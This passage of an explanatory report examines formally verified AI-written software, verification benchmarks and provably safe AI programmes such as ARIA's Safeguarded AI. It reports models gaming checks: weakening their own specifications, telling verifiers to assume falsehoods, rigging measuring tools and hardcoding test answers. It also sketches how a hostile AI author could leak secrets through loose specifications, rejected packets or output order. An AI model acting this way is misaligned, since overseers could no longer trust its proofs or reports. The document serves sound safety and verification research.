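Philipp reports no timing leak that got past the checks, but none of the proofs about the collection would have ruled one out. Even the full specifications of AES and X25519 constrain only the output. A proof of noninterference against an observer who can measure running time would cover timing leaks, and such proofs exist for hardware security modules. The agents' code instead had to pass two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, which look for running times that depend on secrets but can find leaks only in the executions they test. The list of checks includes these tools for AES, X25519, Ed25519, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but not for ML-DSA or the protocols.

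Agents can also write proofs about timing. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental assembly-language cryptography library written entirely by language models. Its Lean proofs show that each routine matches its specified algorithm and runs in constant time, according to a model of the processor.

Tests caught the FrodoKEM and SSH mistakes after the proofs had gone through, but sometimes a proof reveals an error that tests miss. Apple verified its own implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA against the official standards. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), this uncovered a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, push values out of their expected range and produce wrong output. Conventional testing would probably not have found it. The proof for the agents' ML-DSA would reveal such an error only if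 the out-of-range value also caused an overflow or a bad memory access.

The defects in the agents' code look like honest mistakes. A hostile agent could have attacked more simply through the code that obtains random numbers or the code that handles network connections, both of which are outside SPARK. GNATprove checks how the rest of the program calls these wrappers, but not what they do. If a wrapper returned numbers an accomplice could predict, the program would still pass all the proofs, and it would probably pass the test vectors and connect to OpenSSH too. Parfait's specification prevented a similar attack by fixing how the signing device computes its nonces, but here the only defence is for someone to read the wrappers.

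### What the agents' work cost

Philipp reports that three supervised modules, ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype, took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees altogether. FrodoKEM alone took about six hours. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable implementation with the same kind of proof, which is about 40 times as long. Allowing for review and the time spent building the agents' instructions reduces that ratio to about 20.

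The paper's abstract and introduction quote the range of 20 to 40, but that range rests on this one comparison, which Philipp calls "illustrative only". The comparison covers only the shallower kind of proof, so it doesn't indicate how much agents would save on functional correctness, which took 20.5 person-years for seL4. The FrodoKEM proof used in the comparison also missed the defect in that module's encoder.

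The agents produced the remaining post-quantum schemes and protocols with similar effort per module, some in a single run with little supervision. Even if the true saving is much smaller than 20-fold, proofs this shallow no longer seem to take much effort. A person still has to spend time checking that a specification matches its standard.

### Solver answers with certificates

GNATprove uses solvers to look for cases in which a proof obligation fails, and it accepts the obligation if a solver reports that there are none. The report contains nothing the user can inspect. Solvers have bugs, and an agent rewarded for passing the check could end up exploiting one.

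In November 2026, Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, described a system that accepts a solver's answer only with a certificate, much as the Linux patches for eBPF do. Suppose a formula requires all four of these conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y satisfies all four conditions. A certificate for this has two steps. Step 5 derives from conditions 1 and 2 that x is true. If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 derives a contradiction from step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. The checker only has to follow the cited steps, so it can be small enough to verify.

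AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code, specifications and proofs for the new system. No person read the code or the proofs, and three measures are meant to make up for that.

**Frozen specifications.** The agents write each specification in Isabelle, and a person and several reviewing agents examine it. After that, the agents that write the code can report that a specification is unworkable, but the system's tools prevent them from editing it.

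Every certificate format has two verified checkers, except the format for bit-level and floating-point arithmetic, which has only one. One of the two is generated from Isabelle. The other is faster, written in Rust and verified with Verus, a tool that relies on the solver z3. With two checkers, a false certificate would have to pass both. The Rust proofs use a copy of the Isabelle specification. Agents compared the copy with the original line by line and tested the two checkers against each other, but nobody proved that the specifications agree.

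A manifest lists every assumption, parser and output routine that the proofs don't cover and that must therefore be trusted, and a tool compares the list with the code. A person reviews 2,546 lines of Isabelle specifications and 2,538 lines of Verus copies. Parsers, output code and the tools that enforce the rules add about 9,800 trusted lines, which no person reviewed. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust in total. Isabelle's kernel, the compilers and Verus's Rust translator must also be trusted, and Philipp knows of three bugs in that translator that let a user prove something false.

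### What the new checks caught

Verus had sent 3,726 queries to z3 while verifying 20 Rust packages, including the three new checkers. Every answer now has a certificate, and checking the certificates took about as long as the original verification. The other 17 packages were small examples that Philipp and the agents had written, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code. In a separate test with clingo, a solver for problems stated as logical rules, both checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs.

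The work also exposed errors in five solvers and in three proof checkers that are widely used or recent. One of the checkers, drat-trim, reads numbers with a leading zero as base 8. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 010 to be false, it takes 010 to mean 8 and confirms a contradiction that does not exist. None of the solver errors could affect the queries from Verus, so the certificates have removed a risk but have not yet prevented a known false proof in this code.

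One component, which checks how Verus turns a program into solver queries, went through six independent reviews. Four of them found faults, including one that let a specially made file cause the system to certify a false claim. The component had reported complete success each time.

Philipp then planted defects, and the verified checkers and the query validator stopped all 44 that targeted them. Of the 17 aimed at the tools that protect specifications, tests and the manifest, 14 got through. In one case, a verified checker correctly rejected a certificate, but its unverified output routine printed that the certificate was valid. After repairs, the tools stopped all 17, but the repairs were written with those defects in mind. The protective tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that found a way around them could alter both a frozen specification and the record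 that is supposed to reveal the change.

There is a further gap that none of these tools can close. The main theorem about a checker, for a formula F and a certificate P, has the form

accepts(F, P) ⇒ F has no solution

This specification is loose. It never requires the checker to accept anything, so a checker that rejects every certificate satisfies it, like the invoice program that always returns 0. Philipp points out that the theorem would also hold if the checker rejected valid certificates on some hidden signal or copied its input to an extra output. A theorem requiring the checker to accept every valid certificate would rule out those rejections, and confinement would stop the extra output.

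Freezing a specification doesn't make it correct. The FrodoKEM encoder and the SSH key derivation went wrong because nobody had specified what they should compute, and a certified solver would have accepted both programs, as GNATprove did.

Agents can prove more about protocols than the absence of run-time errors, at least for existing code. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used agents to verify the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rely on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor model. The proofs cover guarantees including authentication and forward secrecy (stealing a key today doesn't expose earlier messages). These guarantees depend on what a messaging protocol is for, so they are not narrow in the sense used here,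 but they don't specify every byte the program sends.

### libcrux: verified code by human experts

Mismatched specifications and unproved surroundings are not peculiar to AI agents. libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust by Cryspen, a company founded by verification researchers. Its developers write Rust by hand, translate parts of it into F* with a tool called hax, and prove those parts correct. (Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), so later texts about the dispute use the name CE Labs.)

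In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code, and four are in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, a consultancy that audits cryptographic code, competes with Cryspen, and has released a rival to hpke-rs.

One of the nine bugs caused real decryption failures in Signal. Others appear in Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026):

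- hpke-rs kept its message counter in 32 bits. In release builds, the counter would return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse nonces, which must never repeat under the same key. At a thousand messages a second, that takes about 50 days.
- A related protocol library crashed when it received a single malformed message.
- hpke-rs omitted a check, required by the standard, that the shared secret is not zero. An attacker could force a zero secret and predict the keys.
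- On processors without certain SHA-3 instructions, libcrux used a substitute routine that passed the wrong arguments. GitLab's advisory database confirms that this produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

Proving that all the code is free of run-time errors, as in the agents' collection, would probably have caught the counter bug and the crash. The missing check and the wrong arguments cause no run-time error, so catching them takes a functional specification or a test. libcrux had deep proofs about its core but none about much of the code around it, and the counter bug shows that a shallow proof can be worth having there.

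### Cryspen's answer

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief scientist, replied a week after the first findings. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, but was never meant to guarantee that a library has no bugs. The evidence is HACL*, the older verified library that Parfait also uses. Over nine years, most of the bugs users found were in its small unverified portion, which includes 1,800 lines of C, rather than in the 135,000 lines generated from verified code. Twice, though, the developers found that a specification was wrong and had to change the code and the proofs.

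Bhargavan also says that libcrux is still a pre-release, that its repository documents what has been verified, and that Cryspen doesn't prove that compiled code resists timing attacks. The reply acknowledged two of the reported bugs, both in unverified code, and said that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) answered with three. The simplest concerns a step of ML-KEM that expands a number y stored in d bits. The standard multiplies y by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds. In whole-number arithmetic, that is

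⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The F* specification added 1664 where it should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. For d = 1 and y = 0, it gives 832 instead of 0. The two formulas disagree on every input at four of the five sizes ML-KEM uses, and on 640 of the 2,048 inputs at the other, d = 11. Symbolic Software incorrectly says that they disagree on every input at all five.

Another specification left out a conversion between two representations of a polynomial, and according to one lemma, 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit. Kobeissi counts a fourth fault inside the verified part, a false assumption about multiplication that undermines the proofs about ML-DSA on some Intel processors.

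In both ML-KEM specification errors, the Rust code was right, so users got correct results. A real proof would have failed, because the code doesn't meet either specification. According to Symbolic Software, the build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, in one case because they were slow to run, while the project's documentation listed the modules as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the repository must pass verification of all the code, which contradicts Symbolic Software's account of these modules.

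An unchecked proof gives less assurance than advertised when the developer is honest, and none when the author is untrusted, because the author could change the code to compute something else and the build would still pass.

The companies also disagree about how they treated each other. Symbolic Software says in *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) that Cryspen closed the consultancy's proposed fixes, blocked its account, called its disclosures irresponsible, and then used the fixes without credit. Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), does name Kobeissi as the first to report two of the issues. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

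The same post by Symbolic Software reports five more bugs in related projects. One is in Bertie, a TLS program that researchers had used in verification work. Its client accepts any certificate whose key matches the server's signature, without checking who issued the certificate or which site it belongs to. An attacker could pose as any server, and proofs about the rest of the handshake wouldn't prevent this.

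Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, specifically in whether they documented the limits of verification systematically, ran the proofs automatically, and stated clearly what the proofs covered.

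## Benchmarks that ask models to meet a full specification

The agents' security software and libcrux are individual projects, so they are little evidence of how often a model can produce verified code. Benchmarks measure this by giving many models the same tasks, mostly short functions with functional specifications. In 2025, models failed most of the proofs. By October 2026, agents had completed nearly all the proofs in several of these benchmarks, but models had shown no similar progress in writing the specifications.

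### VERINA and the vericoding benchmark

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 tasks in Lean. The researchers adapted 108 from collections in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and 81 from students' coursework. Each task has an English description, working code, a formal specification and tests. At least two of the researchers reviewed each task. The median program is nine lines long and the median specification is four.

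One task is to remove the item at position k from a list, counting positions from 0. The specification requires k to be a valid position. The result must be one item shorter than the original list, the items before position k must stay where they are, and the later items must each move one position earlier. This is a full specification because only one result meets all the requirements.

The benchmark scores models separately on writing the code, the specification and the proof. With one try per task, the best general model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and an accurate specification for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9%. It completed all three steps in 3.2% of cases. Letting models revise a proof up to 64 times, using Lean's error messages, raised the best proof rate to 20.1%.

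Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" for a different task, in which the model receives only a formal specification and writes the code and proof together. They collected 12,504 specifications, with 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Many started as programming exercises, library documentation or earlier benchmarks, and language models translated them into the other languages. About 10,900 remained after quality checks. Each model usually had five tries per task and received the verifier's errors after each try.

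| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 25% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 31% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 24% | 11% |
| At least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver finds most of the proof once the model supplies loop invariants and similar hints. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself. Verus also requires proof that integers do not overflow, and some of the Verus specifications were poorly translated. The three sets of tasks differ, so the table does not cleanly compare the languages. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used identical specifications of 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Even in Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 40.3% of them.

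The table leaves out about 4,000 Lean tasks whose specifications Bursuc and colleagues considered weaker. GPT-5 solved 38% of these, more than twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how strong the specifications are.

### Proof rates in October 2026

VeriContest, published in May 2026, contains 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust with expert-reviewed Verus specifications. One problem is to reverse the digits of a signed 32-bit number. The specification must also cover numbers like 1,999,999,999, whose reversal doesn't fit into 32 bits, and requires the result 0 for them.

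When VeriContest came out, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, proved 14% of the problems in one try. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), by Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues at the company that makes the verifier, reported proofs for every problem. Their system restates each specification, translates the Rust code into Lean, and turns the specification into one or more theorems. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes, and Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check.

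The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one try and the agents could run Lean as often as they liked. But the change of proof language doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Serbanuta and colleagues ran the benchmark's original Verus test on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 failed only one. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none that it tried, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

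Restating the specifications could also introduce errors, because a weakened restatement would be easier to prove. Test suites checked 658 of the 1,007 restatements, and agents reviewed 211 of the rest and found no mistakes. By that count, neither method covered the remaining 138.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, reported similar progress on VERINA. Their system, EasyProver, uses Claude Fable 5 without extra training and lets agents delegate parts of a proof to other agents. It settled all 189 tasks by proving either the statement or its negation. A proof of the negation shows that the code does not meet the specification. This result replaces the 4.9% from 2025.

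| Ability | VERINA, May 2025 (o3) | VeriContest, May 2026 (GPT-5.5) | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code from a description | 73% | 92% | — |
| Writing the specification | 52% | 48% | — |
| Proving given code against a given specification | 5% | 14% | All VeriContest theorems proved; all VERINA tasks settled |
| All three | 3% | 5% | — |

The October experiments took the code and the specification as given, so they don't change the other rows. The vericoding figures date from September 2025 and are probably far too low for current models.

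Some of the progress may come from models remembering tasks from their training data. *LiveFMBench* (2026) continually updates its tasks because older ones, from GitHub or programming contests, probably overlap with that data. To get harder tasks, Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS, which has a model write Rust solutions to public programming problems, translates them into Lean, and has another agent write statements about them to prove. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements, with 30 minutes for each. The pipeline also writes some false statements on purpose, so some of the unproved ones may be impossible to prove.

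### Testing a specification

A model's specification can be wrong in two directions. It may accept a wrong result or reject a right one. VERINA checks for both by comparing the model's specification with the reference. Let ref(x, y) mean that the reference accepts result y for a valid input x, and let gen(x, y) mean the same for the model's version. The requirements are:

for all valid x and all y: gen(x, y) ⇒ ref(x, y)
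for all valid x and all y: ref(x, y) ⇒ gen(x, y)

The first formula rules out accepting wrong results, and the second rules out rejecting right ones. Ye and colleagues call these properties soundness and completeness, but some other researchers swap the terms.

VERINA's evaluator first uses a language model to try to prove each formula. If that fails, it tests the formula on examples, including outputs that the researchers altered. For example, removing the item at position 2 from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 1, 2, 4, 5, and one altered output is 1, 2, 4. Every item is in the right place, so a specification that omits the length requirement wrongly accepts this output, which exposes the omission. A counterexample proves that a specification is wrong, but a specification that passes all the tests may still be wrong.

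A program can also meet a specification vacuously, without doing anything useful. This happens if no input satisfies the precondition, if the postcondition is simply "true", or if the proof tool generates no proof obligations. Bursuc and colleagues wrote filters for such tricks because models under test had tried some of them, such as telling the verifier to assume a falsehood. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a post on an Ada programming forum, describes an added set of 26 tasks whose scoring tool rejects any submission for which the proof tool GNATprove generated no checks, a mistake the poster had once made.

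Filters like these do not catch weak specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task's writers intended.

### Specifying a sort

Sorting shows how hard it can be to see what a specification leaves open. An obvious requirement is that the output be in order:

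for all i < j: out[i] ≤ out[j]

The empty list satisfies this formula for any input because it has no two items to compare. The specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs the same number of times in both. For the input 3, 1, 2, some possible outputs meet or fail the two requirements as follows.

| Output | In order? | Permutation of the input? |
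|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes |
| empty | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 2 | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 2 | no | yes |

For plain numbers, the two requirements together allow exactly one result. The smallest number must come first, the smallest of the rest must come second, and so on. Swapping equal numbers changes nothing.

Suppose the firm sorts its invoices by amount, and three customers each owe $50. The three invoices have equal keys but different names, so they can appear in 3! = 6 orders, all of which meet the specification. Ten such invoices can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so an untrusted author could convey about 21 bits through the choice of order, as in the account-listing program. The specification becomes full again if it also requires a stable sort, which keeps invoices with equal amounts in their input order.

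A tester can find the missing requirement by altering a correct output and checking whether the specification still accepts it. If the tester swaps two of the $50 invoices, the looser specification accepts the result. The test can't determine whether this is a defect, so the tester has to decide. A firm that trusts the author may not care about the order of equal amounts, and a specification that required a particular order would reject good programs. A firm that doesn't trust the author has a reason to require one.

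### Lahiri on intent

That decision belongs to the user, as Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Intent Formalization* in March 2026. The title phrase refers to translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a tool can check. Even a simple request can be ambiguous: "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model will pick one reading, and the code will look fine either way.

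Lahiri describes specifications ranging from single examples, to assertions that a program checks as it runs, to contracts that a verifier proves, to special-purpose languages from which a tool generates the code. According to Lahiri, the main obstacle is that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, so researchers need ways to test specifications without taking much of the user's time.

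One method scores a specification using only examples of inputs with correct outputs. The specification should accept every correct output, and its score is the share of altered outputs it rejects. Lahiri's example is a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it. Requiring that an element be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists fixes this. In the same evaluation, automated tests found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

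Even the repaired specification is loose, because it allows the common elements in any order, as in the account list. Testing it against altered outputs that only reorder the list would reveal this, but Lahiri wants alterations to resemble natural mistakes, and a hostile author's choice doesn't have to resemble one.

Another method is to ask the user. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri worked on, generates several versions of a program, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user an example to approve or reject. In a small study with 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. TiCoder would not expose a hostile program that misbehaves only on an input its author chose, unless that input happened to be among the examples.

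### Proved programs with the wrong result

Leftpad is a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Programmers have submitted formally verified versions to a public collection called Let's Prove Leftpad. According to the maintainer's article *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025), a critic showed that most, if not all, of these versions misalign some text. For example, when the Lean version pads a Hebrew letter that has three accent-like marks, it adds three dashes too few, because the marks count towards the length but take up no width on the screen.

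The proofs are valid. For padding to length n, they establish that

length(output) = max(n, length(input))

for some definition of length, whereas users wanted the output to be n columns wide on the screen. Computer Things gives reasons why nobody proved that. The core Unicode standard, which defines the characters, is 1,243 pages long, and apparent width also depends on the font. A benchmark that used the formula above would count every one of these functions as a success.

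A missing requirement in a specification can allow theft. In a banking case study in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had a model write a program that transfers money between accounts, along with its formal interface. Farchi proved that no transfer changes the total amount of money, and the proof still applied when new features made the program two and a half times as long. But the interface named the user making the transfer without requiring that user to own the paying account, so it permitted transfers out of a stranger's account. The proof could not reveal this because such a theft doesn't change the total. Farchi found the omission by reading the interface, and one added line fixed it. The proof covered only the specification, so a hostile model could still have written code that ignores the specification.

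A model that writes its own specification may also weaken it to make the proof easier. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, specified and verified ten small Python programs, and fell back on the simplest specification when a demanding one was too difficult. VERINA's end-to-end test guards against this by requiring the model to prove its code against the researchers' specification. AEGIS has a separate agent write each statement before the prover sees it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) instead tests models that rely entirely on their own specifications, which is closer to how people would use them but harder to score.

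### From functions to programs

These benchmarks cover the kind of code that is easiest to specify fully. Bursuc and colleagues say their tasks can typically be solved in fewer than 100 lines. AEGIS includes only pure functions on simple data and leaves out stateful programs and hash tables. Pure functions can only return a result, so a full specification of that result leaves an untrusted author little to exploit besides side channels such as running time.

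Larger programs have side effects, stored data and several threads, and most changes modify existing code. Lahiri's open problems include specifying such systems and specifying a change without restating everything that should stay the same. In seL4, many of the hardest invariants came from pointers and permissions that persist between calls, which the pure functions in AEGIS do not have. The agents' proofs about libsignal show that models can verify larger code, but experts had already spent years working out what the protocol should guarantee.

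Some benchmarks start from existing software. *VeriBench* gives an agent Python code to turn into verified Lean, so the proof applies to a new version of the program. NTP4VC consists of proof obligations from real programs. A system described in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) proved 66 of 300 of them in March 2026, and EasyProver resolved 597 of 600 in October. But proving an obligation is only one step in verifying a program, and the obligation exists only after somebody has decided what to prove.

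Nobody appears to have published a benchmark in which models prove confinement, noninterference or a resource bound for existing code. AEGIS comes closest, since some of its statements concern totality (the program always returns a result without overflowing or reading outside a list) or limits on the size of the output. It mixes these with functional statements, so EasyProver's 52.7% is not a success rate for narrow properties alone. Ganguly and colleagues point out that proving totality can require facts that are irrelevant to the mathematical answer. The limit that keeps the invoice program's total from overflowing is one such fact.

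## What proponents of provably safe AI want proved

AI agents can now prove nearly every statement in several benchmarks, so proponents of provably safe AI mostly have to decide what to prove. Some want a proof about each action an AI takes in the physical world. Others want proofs about particular pieces of security software, or would constrain code so tightly that the model writing it has no choices left.

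### Guardrails on an AI's actions

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence is to build it to "provably satisfy human-specified requirements". An AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so the requirements, called guardrails, restrict its actions. Tegmark and Omohundro think that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove that an action meets these requirements. They would require even an AI whose workings nobody understands to submit a safety proof with each action it recommends, which extends proof-carrying code from programs such as packet filters to actions in the world.

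In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and others describe a family of such approaches. Each needs a safety specification and a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. The paper compares powerful AI to critical infrastructure and argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

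Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank, and the safety specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, the open valve adds at most 5 litres per second, and water gets in no other way. The proof can use an invariant, as the proof about the invoice program's loop did:

level ≤ 95

The invariant holds when the tank is empty, and a tank that satisfies it has not overflowed. It must also still hold after each further second. It does if the valve is always shut when the level is above 90 litres, because the level can then rise only from 90 litres or less, and so to 95 at most.

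The proof needs just one fact about the AI, and a simple device between the AI and the valve could enforce it. But the specification still allows the AI to leave the tank empty, or to send a message to somebody downstream by timing when it opens the valve. The tank can also overflow if the real pipe delivers 12 litres per second, because the level can jump from 90 to 102 litres, although the proof is still valid.

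A guardrail like this one resembles a narrow property, since it is short and doesn't specify what the tank is for. Unlike confinement, it refers to things outside the computer, so somebody has to add a model of those things to the trusted base. In both proposals, people write the requirements and the AI at most helps prove them.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme originally aimed to build a gatekeeper that would check an AI's plans before anyone carried them out. ARIA (2025) planned tools that experts in a field would use to write its world models and specifications, while groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risk. For the programme's machine-learning strand, ARIA wanted models that could verify a given plan against the specification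 and the world model. It also wanted trained controllers with guarantees over a limited period.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis as revised in May 2026, gives an example of such a specification, an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. In simplified form, with ε for the extra risk that stakeholders accept:

P(harm | plan) ≤ P(harm | do nothing) + ε

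Suppose the chance of a blackout in a given week is 1 in 1,000 if the AI does nothing, and ε is 1 in 10,000. Doing nothing always passes. A hostile AI could also exploit the allowance deliberately, with a plan that works well unless two particular power lines fail in the same hour, in which case it blacks out the grid. The world model estimates the chance of that double failure at 1 in 20,000 per week, so the plan stays within the limit, but an accomplice who knows about it can cut both lines. The bound protects against random failures, so it doesn't cover failures that an adversary causes on purpose.

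In April 2025, nine teams in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme were preparing applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes one that would write safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*.

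ARIA then cancelled the £18 million strand that was to pay a separate team to develop specialised models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that this no longer made sense because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the physical applications, which were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers falsified. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, is building open-source tools for AI-assisted verification and will apply them to cybersecurity first.

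### What ARIA now asks teams to prove

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for security software whose "key security properties" have machine-checked proofs. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes six possible targets and sketches a specification for each.

| Target | What the sketch requires | What stays outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for a private network | Devices can discover and reach only what the access policy permits, even after keys change or access ends | The encrypted tunnels, the issuing of identities |
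| SSH server | The server handles each input as the standard prescribes or rejects it, and opens a session only after a valid login | Cryptographic algorithms, the operating-system kernel |
| TLS 1.3 server | The same for TLS, with the strongest settings that both sides support | Cryptographic algorithms, certificate checks, side channels |
| Output filter for an AI model | Every output passes through all the declared checks, in order | Whether the checks are any good |
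| Proof checker | It accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms | The programs and AI systems that write the proofs |
| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools, files and network addresses for which it holds capabilities | Whether the agent uses them well |

The output filter and the agent runtime need only narrow properties. The two servers need functional specifications, but loose ones. A server that refuses every connection would satisfy its sketched specification, and so would a proof checker that rejects every proof. ARIA also judges whether each system is practical to deploy, so a useless one would fail on that criterion.

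The SSH sketch permits the server to reject any input, so a hostile author could make it reject a well-formed packet whenever a chosen bit of its private key is 1. An accomplice could then read a 256-bit key in 256 connections. Requiring the server to accept every valid packet would close this particular channel. The call's claim that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" is true of the proof, but it is true of the code only for the properties the specification covers.

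The teams write the specifications themselves, and ARIA requires them to publish their specifications and proofs. A red team can watch them work and gets one week in every eight to attack the result. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the assumptions behind a proof may not hold in use. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as agents take over the proving. The programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected could help set the requirements.

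The call excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, faulty configuration, tampering with the software supply chain, or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. The projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. In November, ARIA was still inviting further applications on its *Safeguarded AI* page and promising to name the chosen teams "in the coming months", so the call has not yet produced a proved component.

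### Leaving a coding model no choices

*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) argues for constraining coding models far more tightly than ARIA's sketches would. Regehr, a computer scientist who builds software tools, observes that models do badly at whatever nobody checks. Regehr therefore proposes surrounding the model with executable oracles, programs that automatically judge some aspect of its code, including tests, fuzzers (which generate random inputs), instruction counters and formal verifiers. Regehr calls the ideal of leaving the model zero degrees of freedom "aspirational".

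Code can pass ordinary tests and still behave wrongly in many ways. A C compiler written by Claude passed a large established test suite but translated some programs wrongly because of 34 bugs. Regehr thinks the developers would have prevented these bugs if they had run two random C program generators throughout development.

Oracles that pull in opposite directions work better. Regehr asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write functions for a compiler that work out which bits of a result are certain, as the eBPF verifier does. Suppose a four-bit number ends in 0, its other bits are unknown, and the program adds 1. With "?" for an unknown bit, the possible answers include these:

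| Answer | Covers every possible result? | Says as much as it can? |
|---|---|---|
| ???? | yes | no |
| 0001 | no | it says too much |
| ???1 | yes | yes |

A checker for correctness alone would accept the useless answer in the top row, and a score for precision alone would favour the wrong answer in the row below. Using both leaves only ???1. The two loose requirements therefore form a full specification, and Codex produced better functions than Regehr had seen in any real compiler. The functions were rather long because nothing limited their length.

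Regehr's goal covers more than a full specification, which defines a program's results but not its speed, structure or readability. But its guarantee is weaker, because most of the oracles check only a sample of inputs. An untrusted author who knows the sample can write code that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. Regehr has seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig a measuring tool, and write the expected answers to specific tests into a program. Regehr lists security among the qualities that no available oracle fully checks, and advises against using model-written code where security is critical, at least in the near future.

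Anyone who wants zero freedom in a program's results also has to know when they have reached it. For a single function this is itself a statement to prove. If spec(x, y) means that the specification accepts result y for input x, the specification leaves no choice when

for all x, y, y′: spec(x, y) and spec(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′

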